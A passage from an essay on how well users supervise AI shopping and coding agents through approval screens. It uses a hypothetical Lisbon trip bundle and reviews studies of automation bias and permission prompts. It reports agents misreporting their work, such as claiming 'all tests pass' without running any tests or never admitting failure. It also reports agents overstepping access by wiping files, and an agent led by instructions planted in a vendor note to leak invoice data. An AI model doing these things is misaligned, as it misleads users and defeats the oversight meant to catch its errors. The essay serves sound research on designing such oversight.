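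The same reasoning applies to the Lisbon bundle. Suppose the user values their time at €20 an hour and wants to avoid unwanted charges as large as the €319 lounge membership. Suppose also that each of the five contracts takes nine minutes to read, about as long as a software licence, and that a user who reads about the charge always notices and removes it.

| What the user reads | Time | Cost of that time | Worth reading if such a charge appears in more than |
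|---|---|---|---|
| All five contracts | 45 minutes | €15 | 1 bundle in 21 |
| A short description of each item | 3 minutes | €1 | 1 bundle in 319 |
| One line giving the later charges | 10 seconds | €0.06 | 1 bundle in about 5,700 |

Reading all five contracts makes sense only if the agent is quite bad, but almost anyone should read the single line. The possible loss is the same in every row, so whether reading makes sense depends mainly on how much text the user must read to find the important fact.

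Reading cookie banners is much harder to justify by this calculation. Nouwens and colleagues found that where banners described the companies that would receive data, the descriptions took about 32 minutes to read on average. Reading them would cost the same user nearly €11 for one website, and few people could estimate the monetary value of the harm this would prevent.

Some evidence suggests that people weigh the effort of reading against the benefit in this way. Bakos and colleagues found that shoppers were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, where they had more reason to be suspicious. But Herley's argument explains why people skip long documents better than it explains why they miss short ones. Unticking a few boxes takes seconds, yet pre-ticking them had a very large effect in the German experiment. Habituation also makes people less attentive whether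 or not the next prompt is worth reading.

The calculation also treats the chance of a bad surprise as fixed, but sellers can work out which parts of a screen people skip and put their charges there. A user who stops reading because nothing has ever gone wrong may then face a higher risk than before. Users also have to guess the risk, because their estimate leaves out any unwanted charges they failed to notice.

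### From banners to bundles

People act on what the first screen shows, and this is the finding most likely to hold for agents. Nouwens and colleagues concluded that anything a user had to click or scroll to see "might as well not exist". Chrome users opened the "Help me understand" explanation on only 1.6% of certificate warnings. A cancellation policy behind a link, or an activity log such as the one Muse keeps, will therefore inform few people before they approve a transaction, though it is useful to an investigator afterwards.

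Spending money probably makes people check the price, and perhaps the dates and destination, more than the terms. Money is the best reason to expect more care with purchases than with cookie banners, and €1,168 is enough to make most people look twice. A bundle prompt is also about what the user asked for, while a cookie banner interrupts another task. But the software shoppers were spending money too, and hardly any of them opened the contract. Checking the price more closely would not help the Lisbon user much. It is correct and under the limit, so the check would reassure them.

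The success of the malware warnings is harder to repeat with confirmation prompts. Malware warnings appear only when something is probably wrong, and the right response is nearly always to leave. A confirmation prompt appears for every purchase, and if the agent works well, the right response is usually to approve. In that respect it is closer to Chrome's certificate warning, which most people dismissed. Separate research has examined how people supervise systems that are usually right.

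People may read approval prompts less carefully the more often they see them. Someone whose agent buys groceries every week could be approving without reading within a month or two. Someone who books two trips a year won't see enough bundle prompts to form that habit, although they may bring it from other screens. Splitting each bundle into separate approvals would make each decision simpler, but the Lisbon trip would then need five prompts instead of one, and users would tire of them sooner.

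A bundle also requires more of the user than any of the older prompts did. On most cookie banners, users face roughly the same decision about every company listed, and even then almost nobody made a selective choice. The Lisbon prompt covers five different purchases, and a sensible person might have a different reason to accept or refuse each one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) adds that, with agents, the information needed to judge an action may be in earlier steps and not in the prompt at all. The trade-off between the car and the refund in the Lisbon case is an example.

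## Do people catch the mistakes of a system that is usually right?

Suppose the Lisbon agent had listed all five purchases on the screen, with "non-refundable" beside the hotel and "then €29 a month" beside the lounge. The user could still approve both purchases. They might not read the screen, because the agent has already booked ten trips without a problem. Psychologists call this automation complacency, which means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Or they might read it, see that the room is non-refundable, remember asking for a refundable one, and book it anyway because the agent has labelled the bundle "best match". This is automation bias, which means following an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it.

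A designer needs to know whether a user is complacent or deferring to the agent. Printing "non-refundable" in larger type might help a complacent user, but it does little for someone who has read the word and deferred anyway. Neither description fits the user in the original example, who saw only "Lisbon trip, €1,168" and could not have spotted a mistake from that.

Saying that people do "too little checking" implies that some amount would be enough. The psychologist Neville Moray objected that researchers called people complacent without first working out how much checking the system needed. Someone who rarely inspects a very reliable machine may be right to do so. This reasoning can excuse a user who skips all five contracts, but hardly one who skips a single line about later charges.

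### Experiments in simulated cockpits

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers steer and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulation while an automated system watched the engine gauges and dealt with faults. Occasionally the system failed to react to a fault, and the volunteer had to notice and step in. The system's reliability stayed the same throughout for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

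The volunteers caught about four in five of the erratic system's failures, but about one in three of the steady system's. Some of the steady systems handled little more than half of the faults, so people seem to have relaxed because the system was predictable, not only because it was good. In a second experiment, the volunteers only had to watch the gauges, and they caught nearly every failure with either system.

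People can evidently supervise a machine well when that is their only task. But people use a shopping agent so they can do something else in the meantime. A user who approves a trip while cooking dinner is in much the same position as the volunteers who were also flying the plane.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students fly a basic simulator, half of them with an aid that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. The students knew that the instruments were always right.

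When the aid failed to mention events that the instruments showed, students with the aid missed roughly four in ten of them, while students who had only the instruments missed hardly any. Skitka and her colleagues called these misses errors of omission. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, which is an error of commission. On the improved Lisbon screen, a user would make an error of omission by overlooking the lounge charge because the agent didn't flag it, and an error of commission by accepting the hotel because the agent recommended it.

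Omission errors resemble complacency, and researchers haven't always distinguished complacency from automation bias in the same way. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to each. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice doesn't cure it. They also concluded that automation bias affects both teams and individuals, and that training and instructions can't prevent it.

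In an experiment with two-person crews and people working alone, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following the system's wrong advice) but not errors of omission (missing problems it didn't flag). Adding a second person made no difference to either. Experiencing failures may help more than instruction. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people who had seen an aid fail during training checked it more carefully afterwards.

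If shoppers behave like the crews, a notice that reads "your agent can make mistakes" might make the Lisbon user question the hotel, but it probably wouldn't help them notice the lounge. Asking a partner to look over the booking may not help much either.

### Why rare mistakes are harder to spot

Airport screeners and radiologists have a related problem, because nearly everything they examine is harmless. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures and varied how many of the pictures contained one. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and become more likely to answer that nothing is there.

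The last column below works out what those rates would mean over 1,000 pictures.

| Pictures containing a tool | Share of tools missed | Tools missed per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 500 in 1,000 | 7% | 35 |
| 100 in 1,000 | 16% | 16 |
| 10 in 1,000 | 30% | 3 |

If approving purchases works in a similar way, each approval becomes a weaker check as the agent becomes more reliable. A user whose agent errs in one bundle out of a hundred would be less likely to catch a given error than a user whose agent errs in every other bundle.

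An agent that rarely errs will probably leave its users with fewer bad purchases, even if they check it badly. In the table, the number of missed tools falls from 35 to 3 as tools become rarer, because the drop in targets outweighs the drop in vigilance. But it would be a mistake to assume that users who tap to approve a purchase will catch the same share of errors however rare errors become. Suppose a company tests its users on proposals of which half are wrong and finds that they miss 7% of the bad ones. It might expect users of an agent with a 1% error rate to approve fewer than one bad purchase per 1,000 proposals. On the figures in the table, they would approve three.

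People missed some of the tools because a finger slipped. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let people take back their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared. But *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* (Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, 2009) found that the effect survived in harder searches. An undo button on a purchase would therefore help people who realise at once that they tapped too quickly, but not those who never saw the problem.

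Searching a picture is also easier than checking a bundle in one respect, because Wolfe's volunteers knew they were looking for a tool, while the Lisbon user doesn't know whether to look for a wrong date, a missing refund or an extra subscription. But the volunteers had none of their own money at stake.

### What programmers do with approval prompts

Most of the evidence on how people approve an AI agent's actions comes from programming. A coding agent may ask for permission before it runs a command, changes a file or goes online, so its user can face dozens or hundreds of requests a day.

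Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission prompts. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones, and they said, "So after that, I stopped caring." Another described reading nothing when they had three hours left before a deadline.

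These are self-reports, so they probably overstate how careful people are. They do suggest that programmers choose where to focus their attention instead of simply running out of it. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to supervise an agent as long as dangerous requests look dangerous. On the Lisbon screen, a user with these habits would probably check the €540 hotel more closely than the lounge, which costs €0 today.

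In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to people's files. Of these, 158 described actual harm, such as a wiped drive or lost personal documents, and the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses. They traced each report to one or more causes and found that failures in the user's review contributed to 105.

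In 80 of the 105 reports, the approval was automatic, so nobody reviewed the bad request. Some users had turned on a setting, often called "YOLO mode", that lets the agent do anything without asking, because otherwise they would have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Only 31 reports involved a prompt with too little information for the user, and some of these also involved automatic approval. In one, the agent asked to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Approving "Lisbon trip, €1,168" is similar, since the description is accurate but the problem is in the details it summarizes.

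The reports can't show how often human review works, because people post when an agent erases a drive but rarely when they read a prompt and click "no". The collection also has no count of approvals that went well. It is better evidence of how agents behave after a mistake. In 68% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. A user who waits for the agent to point out a problem is therefore likely to make the same omission errors as the students in the flight simulator.

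### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex. The company was also explaining its decision to replace most of those prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to present human review as weak.

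A high approval rate is also what a good agent would earn. As Anthropic acknowledges, most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and a careful person would approve those too. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 30 go against the user's instructions. Three very different reviewers could then all end up approving 97%:

| Reviewer | Bad proposals refused, out of 30 | Good proposals refused, out of 970 | Overall approval | Bad proposals approved |
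|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything and never errs | 30 | 0 | 97% | 0% |
| Catches half of the bad ones | 15 | 15 | 97% | 50% |
| Refuses at random | 1 | 29 | 97% | 97% |

The last column gives the unsafe approval rate, the share of proposals violating the user's instructions that the reviewer approves. We can't calculate it from the overall approval rate without knowing which proposals were bad. Changes in the overall rate are also ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure of 93% for that rate. A rise to 97% could mean that users had stopped reading or that the agent had stopped proposing bad commands.

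Anthropic has one comparison that seems to avoid this problem. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single permission requests. So users of the product are willing to say no. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a command to list the files in a folder, and rejecting a plan may be how a programmer asks for changes. The gap could reflect the quality of the proposals as easily as how carefully users review them.

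The 97% also leaves out people who have turned off the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. The figure may therefore exclude people who found the prompts pointless or trusted the agent completely.

Salerno and colleagues advise against treating past approvals as a guide to what users want, because repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or a deadline. If a shopper has accepted travel insurance five times, an agent that starts adding it without asking may be mistaking inattention for a lasting preference.

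To tell careful users from those who approve without checking, researchers need to show them a proposal they already know is bad. Anthropic had a research vendor run such a test with 1,053 paid testers in a coding environment. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

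The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although people who get through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Showing fewer prompts wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because testers approved more than four in five of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

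The result probably exaggerates how careless programmers are with their own work. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where none of their own projects were at risk, and they may have assumed that nothing there could do any harm. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Still, 13.6% is so low that real users could be three times as likely to catch a dangerous command and still miss most of them.

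### From code to shopping

Shoppers may do better than that, because they understand hotels better than most people understand shell commands. The closest evidence comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an experiment with people in the United States who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day that included email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them. Participants saw a plain-language description of what each action would do, including any amount of money involved.

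One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the excessive ones, taking about eight seconds over each decision. They were plainly not rubber-stamping everything. Two of the excessive actions closely resemble the Lisbon extras, and about two-thirds of the group turned each of them down:

| Action nobody had asked for | Share who approved it |
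|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |

People may approve an action they didn't ask for because they want it, rather than because they failed to check. Most would probably be happy for an agent to confirm their flight, and some would be glad of the insurance. In the agency-law terms used earlier, they may have knowingly accepted a departure from their instructions. Yan's 40% therefore includes people who agreed as well as people who didn't notice, and the share who missed something they would have refused may be well below it. The dangerous command in Anthropic's test is a cleaner measure, because hardly any programmer would want to run it.

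The prevalence effect also suggests caution about Yan's result. Seven of the 18 actions were excessive, which is a very high rate, and participants had good reason to be suspicious after the first two or three. People supervising an agent that overstepped once a month might catch a smaller share. But another part of the experiment doesn't fit the prevalence effect well. A second group of 44 people had an automated reviewer that let eight safe actions through and asked them about the other ten, seven of which were excessive. Although most of the actions they saw were excessive, they approved 46% of the excessive ones, slightly more than the group that had to decide on everything. The difference could easily be chance, but if it is real, perhaps people assumed that the reviewer had already dealt with anything serious.

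Participants reported a strong sense of control in every version of the experiment, including a third one, based on rules set in advance, in which more of the excessive actions went ahead. A company therefore learns little about whether customers would catch their agent's mistakes by asking whether they feel in charge of it.

Several differences between coding and shopping should make shoppers more careful. Shoppers see fewer prompts, spend their own money, and can usually tell without technical knowledge whether they wanted an item. A bundle is also more like one of Claude Code's plans than a single command, and people do push back on plans.

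People who use an agent for transactions may take longer to notice its mistakes than programmers do. Programmers often find out quickly when an agent has done damage. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how soon users noticed, 83% noticed at once, although damage that nobody notices seldom gets reported. The lounge charge would appear on a bank statement in the second month, and the user might never connect it with the trip.

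People may also check today's shopping agents more carefully than they will check later ones. The agents in Visa's test went wrong so often that anyone using one would soon learn to check. If agents improve until nearly every bundle is fine, the experiments on complacency and rare targets suggest that people will check less and catch a smaller share of the errors. A 2026 test of users' attention could therefore be out of date within a few versions of the agent, even if the confirmation screen stayed the same.

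Unlike the Lisbon user, Yan's participants also got a separate prompt for each action, so those who refused the lounge pass could still accept the ride to the airport.

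## What should the confirmation screen show?

The prompt "Lisbon trip, €1,168. Confirm" leaves out nearly everything that might make the user refuse. A longer screen could include that information, but it would take longer to read and might deter people from purchases they would have been happy with. Hossain and colleagues measured all of these effects by having people judge an agent's requests on four different screens.

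### Four screens compared

In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and after reading them the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

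Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of the four screens. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules, for a total of 960 decisions.

The plain prompt had only a short description of the action. The second screen added the exact details, such as which file would go to whom. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done, in order. The fourth organised the same facts as the log around what approval would lead to. In the invoice example, text above the buttons stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor.

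| Screen | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Volunteers who saw the exact details approved 43.3% of the bad requests, close to the 40% of excessive actions that Yan's participants approved from plain-language descriptions. Adding the instruction and the history lowered the volunteers' approval rate to 32.5%.

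Organising the information may also have helped, but this is much less certain. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequences screen cut bad approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. But the 95% interval is wide, from a cut of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, because only 20 people used each screen. The researchers also didn't preregister the study (commit to a plan of analysis before seeing the data), and they describe the results as exploratory. The evidence that the consequences screen saves time is slightly better, since the typical decision took about five seconds less than with the log.

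The consequences screen didn't help people catch problems that they could see only by connecting several earlier steps. They approved 7 out of 30 of these bad requests with either screen. This suggests the screen may not help users notice the Lisbon trade-off between the car and the refund.

The experiment may also make plain prompts look worse than they are. The two simpler screens left out the user's instruction, and the volunteers were working from a scenario. A user who had written the instruction an hour earlier would probably remember some of it.

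### The cost of a better screen

Suppose users review 1,000 bundles, 20 of which are bad, and approve and refuse at the same rates as the volunteers. The times below are rough because they treat the median decision time as the average.

| Screen | Bad bundles approved, out of 20 | Good bundles refused, out of 980 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 11.0 | 82 | 4.5 hours |
| Exact details | 8.7 | 98 | 6.5 hours |
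| Full log | 6.5 | 123 | 10.7 hours |
| Consequences | 4.8 | 139 | 9.2 hours |

The consequences screen would stop about six more bad bundles than the plain prompt, but users would spend roughly 4.7 more hours deciding. They would also refuse 57 more good bundles, or about nine for each extra bad bundle stopped.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad bundle does. If users' time is worth €20 an hour, as before, and sorting things out after refusing a good bundle takes ten minutes, the extra reading costs €94 and the extra refusals cost €191, or about €46 for each bad bundle stopped. That is worth paying to prevent an unwanted €319 membership, but not to avoid getting the wrong brand of coffee.

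Both screens would probably let more bad bundles through in real life. Half of the requests in the experiment were bad, compared with 2% here, so the prevalence effect would be stronger. The volunteers' suspicion probably also led them to refuse some good requests, so the 57 extra refusals may be an overestimate.

It is harder to guess how the gap between the detailed and plain screens would change. A user who has approved 200 good bundles in a row may have stopped reading, in which case the detailed screen is no better than the plain one. Hossain and colleagues recommend that later experiments vary the share of bad requests.

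### Rewriting the Lisbon screen

Hossain and colleagues based the consequences screen on four principles:

- Restate the user's intent. The screen quotes the original instruction word for word, so that the user doesn't have to rely on memory or on the agent's version of it.
- Bind the approval to the exact action. The screen shows what will actually happen, taken from a separate record of the agent's actions and not from the agent's description of them. If the details change after approval, the system checks again.
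- Combine the consequences. One statement gives the overall effect of the new action together with everything the agent has already done.
- Keep every claim checkable. The user can open the evidence for each statement, and the screen admits it when evidence is missing.

A Lisbon screen based on these principles needs a few more invented details. Suppose that the flight and the car hire are refundable and that the user can cancel the insurance within 14 days. Suppose also that the agent looked for refundable rooms only up to €572, the most it could spend on a hotel after paying for everything else. The screen might then look like this:

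> You asked for a "Lisbon trip under €1,200, refundable if possible." This hotel is non-refundable. The agent found no refundable room for €572 or less, which is what your budget leaves after the extras below. Without the extras you could spend €780 on a room, but the agent has not looked for refundable rooms at that price. You didn't ask for the extras, which are car hire, insurance and a lounge membership, but you can switch on any that you want.

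| Switch | Item | Today | Later in the first year | If you change your mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Flight | €420 | – | Full refund until departure |
| On | Hotel | €540 | – | No refund |
| Off | Car hire | €160 | – | Full refund until pick-up |
| Off | Insurance | €48 | – | Full refund for 14 days |
| Off | Lounge membership | €0 | €319 (€29 a month from the second month) | Cancel in this app at any time |

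> Buttons: "Buy flight and hotel: €960 today, €0 later" · "Look for a refundable room" · "Not now"

If the user switched everything on, the first button would change to "Buy all five: €1,168 today, €319 later, €287 over your limit". The user can still buy with one tap, but the tap now covers only what the user has left on or switched on.

The extras start switched off because pre-ticked boxes raised acceptance so much in the German cookie experiment. Some users will miss a car they would have enjoyed, but they can see the offer and add it in a second. Each switch changes only its own item, so users can now refuse the lounge and keep the flight.

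The middle button follows a recommendation from Salerno and colleagues that agents distinguish between a user rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. A Lisbon user who dislikes the hotel may be happy with the dates, flight and budget. If the only alternative to buying is "cancel", the agent can't identify the problem and may start again from nothing. Salerno and colleagues also ask for clearer information about which actions people can reverse, which the last column provides.

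The text above the table explains the trade-off between the car and the refund, since users are unlikely to work it out from a list of items. It also states that the agent didn't search for more expensive refundable rooms. With a shorter, vaguer line such as "no refundable rooms available", the user would think that none existed.

This screen takes perhaps 40 seconds to read. At €20 an hour, that is about 22 cents of the user's time, so it is worth reading if a surprise as large as the lounge fee turns up in more than about one bundle in 1,400. But if the weekly groceries match the user's instruction, with no new items and no later charges, one line and a price would be enough. Keeping those prompts short also makes users more likely to notice the longer ones.

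The Lisbon screen does more than the one in the experiment to point out departures from the instruction, so the 24.2% figure doesn't apply to it. Hossain and colleagues described each action's effect but never labelled it a violation, because that would have given their screen an unfair advantage over the log. "You didn't ask for car hire" is close to such a label, and it should make departures easier to catch if the software has identified them correctly.

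### Getting people to look

A confirmation screen doesn't help users who tap before reading it. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested several ways of drawing attention to the most important text in a dialog box. Some only changed the text's appearance, for example by using yellow letters on black. Others locked the risky button until the user had waited a few seconds, swiped the mouse across the text or retyped it.

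In the first experiment, more than 2,000 people who were trying out online games saw what looked like a request to install Microsoft software. For some, the publisher's name was spelled "Miicr0s0ft". The misspelling made almost no difference with an ordinary dialog, where 61% of people installed the suspicious version and 63% the genuine-looking one. When the dialog highlighted the publisher's name and locked the button for five seconds, 31% installed the suspicious version and 60% the genuine-looking one. The delay evidently helped people tell the two apart and didn't just discourage them from installing.

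But heavier friction can also deter people from approving harmless requests. In a smaller experiment on permissions for an online game, requiring people to retype the permission reduced approvals of dangerous permissions from 51% to 7%, but it also reduced approvals of harmless ones from 57% to 23%. A travel site that made customers retype "non-refundable" would probably lose quite a few who were happy with the room.

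The third experiment tested what happens once people are used to a dialog. Participants clicked "yes" on the same dialog as many times as they could, until its text changed to tell them to click "no". Only 14% noticed immediately with the ordinary dialog, and only 15% with the yellow-and-black version, which had done fairly well in the first experiment. With the designs that locked the button, between 44% and 74% noticed. The true benefit of locking may be smaller, because people who were fed up with the lock had an extra reason to try "no".

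In *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), the group repeated this experiment with some people who had seen the dialog only a few times. With the ordinary dialog, heavy repetition cut the share who responded to the change by a factor of three. It also weakened some of the attention-drawing designs, but not the two that made people interact with the changed text.

The Lisbon screen could require the user to tap the words "No refund" before the buy button works. The lounge membership doesn't need this extra step, because the user already has to switch it on. In the 2013 experiments, swiping still added three or four seconds after people had learned to do it. That is a short delay when booking a non-refundable €540 room, but it would be irritating on every order of milk.

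These designs depend on someone knowing in advance which words matter. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues chose the words themselves, but a shopping agent's software would have to choose them for every bundle. Highlighting the wrong line could draw the user's attention away from the one that matters.

### Getting people to think

Drawing attention to a warning doesn't eliminate automation bias, so some designers also use "cognitive forcing", making people think about a decision before they can accept a recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals by swapping one ingredient for another. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Sometimes participants saw the advice and an explanation straight away. In the forcing designs, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a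 button before they could see it.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people who saw its advice straight away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using a forcing design. But the full task also involved choosing a replacement, and there the rates were 30% and 26%, a smaller difference that could be chance. People with no AI found the right ingredient on these questions 49% of the time, compared with 27% for people with a forcing design and 8% for people who saw the advice straight away.

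Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best kept them from following bad advice, so a company that chose its checkout design by customer satisfaction would tend to drop the features that worked. On average, the forcing designs gave more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the customers who need it least.

Later results are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on an AI's plan for a writing task together with its draft, which is more like a bundle. They divided 214 people into four groups. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another answered "what if" questions about changing a step, a third answered both, and a control group answered neither.

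The group that answered questions about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans and drafts. It did clearly better than the "what if" group, but not clearly better than the control group. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group came out less accurate than the control group. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful.

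*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation in AI conversations, cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. This is a reason to keep the Lisbon screen short, since reading five contracts to check the agent's work could take as much effort as booking the trip without it.

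None of this is good evidence for adding a quiz to the checkout. If the agent interrupts the user with a question, it should be one that only the user can answer, such as "Would you give up the car to get a refundable hotel?" Asking before building the bundle would be better still.

### Faster checking, false confidence

A clearer display can also make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. For half of the questions, the participants had the usual long record of steps and screenshots. For the rest, they also had a list of the agent's assumptions and a list of the task's requirements, with a green tick beside each requirement the agent had apparently met. Both lists linked to the evidence.

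Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly spot a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the old one. Accuracy hardly changed (77% with the new display and 73% with the old). But when participants mistook a wrong answer for a right one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. All of these estimates are shaky because there were only 12 participants.

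The source of the ticks plausibly explains the extra confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own reasoning, so the display showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement. One participant accepted answers because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all "make sense to me".

The original Lisbon bundle would get a green tick for "under €1,200", even though the lounge membership will push the total over that limit. It is safer to show the amounts due today and later and let the user compare them with the limit.

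Participants found the list of assumptions useful, and some wanted to change choices they disagreed with, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't conclude that agents should hide their assumptions. On the Lisbon screen, a user who disagrees that the trip needs a car can leave it off.

### Who should write the summary?

Having the agent describe its own work is the simplest way to fill in the screen, but it is risky because the description may be wrong. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant was using an agent to order a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

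Larger collections of agents' work contain similar mistakes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with automatic logs of what the agents had done in 5,851 sessions. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omissions are unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and nobody wants to read about them all. But some reports contained claims that the log didn't support. One agent reported that "all tests pass" when it hadn't run any tests.

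Reports also tended to match what the agent did when it followed its plan, but when it departed from the plan, they tended to resemble the plan more than the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied only programming and don't claim that the agents meant to mislead anyone. If shopping agents behave in the same way, though, one that set out to find a refundable room and settled for something else might describe the trip it had planned, leaving the user unaware of a change they needed to know about.

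Agents are also poor at reporting failure. *CURA* (2026) examined 71 failed runs by an agent performing desktop computer tasks. The agent ended 64 of the runs by claiming it had completed the task, and it never declared that it had failed in any of the 71.

The software can fill in most of the Lisbon screen without relying on the agent's description of the purchase. It can copy the instruction from the user's message and take the prices, cancellation terms and renewal dates from the sellers' checkouts. If a price changes after the user taps to confirm but before the payment goes through, the software can stop and ask again. Comparing the basket with the instruction is the difficult part, and a separate program could do that.

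*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes one such arrangement. The shopping agent is told to complete the purchase and not to bother the user unless necessary, which gives it a reason to overlook problems. A second, cheaper model sees only the shopper's known concern and the product information, not those instructions, and judges whether the information settles the concern. If it doesn't, the agent must ask the user to confirm before buying the product. In the Lisbon example, the second model would compare "refundable if possible" with the hotel's terms.

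A separate checker makes mistakes too. Hossain and colleagues built a program to supply the statements for their consequences screen and tested it on 120 cases that broke the user's rules. It flagged 107, missed seven and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. It also raised five false alarms in 120 harmless cases. Without the user's own rules, it raised 15 false alarms and caught 30 of the 80 violations that built up over several steps, down from 69. A generic list of risky purchases would therefore be a poor substitute for checking against what the user asked for.

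The program also needs complete records. When some were missing, it caught only 51 of those 80 violations. Shopping records will often have gaps, because most agent orders still go through ordinary store pages, and some of those pages' layouts hide later charges. If the checker can't find the renewal terms for the lounge, the screen should read "later charges unknown", not "€0".

Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could cause the same automation bias their screen was supposed to prevent. They want a follow-up experiment that shows people deliberately false summaries. In the Lisbon example, researchers could print "Full refund" beside the non-refundable hotel, link to the hotel's real terms, and count how many people notice the error. People rarely open licences and help pages, so few would probably follow the link.

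## When does a confirmation screen become unlawful manipulation?

A confirmation screen might omit the €29 lounge charge because the software failed to find it, or because the company noticed that more people tap "Confirm" when it isn't shown. The user can't tell which happened, but in the second case the screen is a dark pattern, an interface design that deceives users, manipulates them or impairs their free choice.

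Definitions of dark patterns differ on whether the manipulation must be intentional. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) limits the term to interfaces whose designers "knowingly" confuse or manipulate people, while California's privacy law looks mainly at the effect on the user. The difference matters for AI agents because software may generate each summary anew, so an omission may not be anyone's decision.

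### How far a design can push people

Luguri and Strahilevitz offered almost 2,000 American adults an identity-theft protection plan at the end of a survey. The plan was free for six months and then cost a monthly fee, much like the lounge membership. Participants believed they would pay with their own money if they accepted, but the researchers never charged anyone and explained the deception afterwards.

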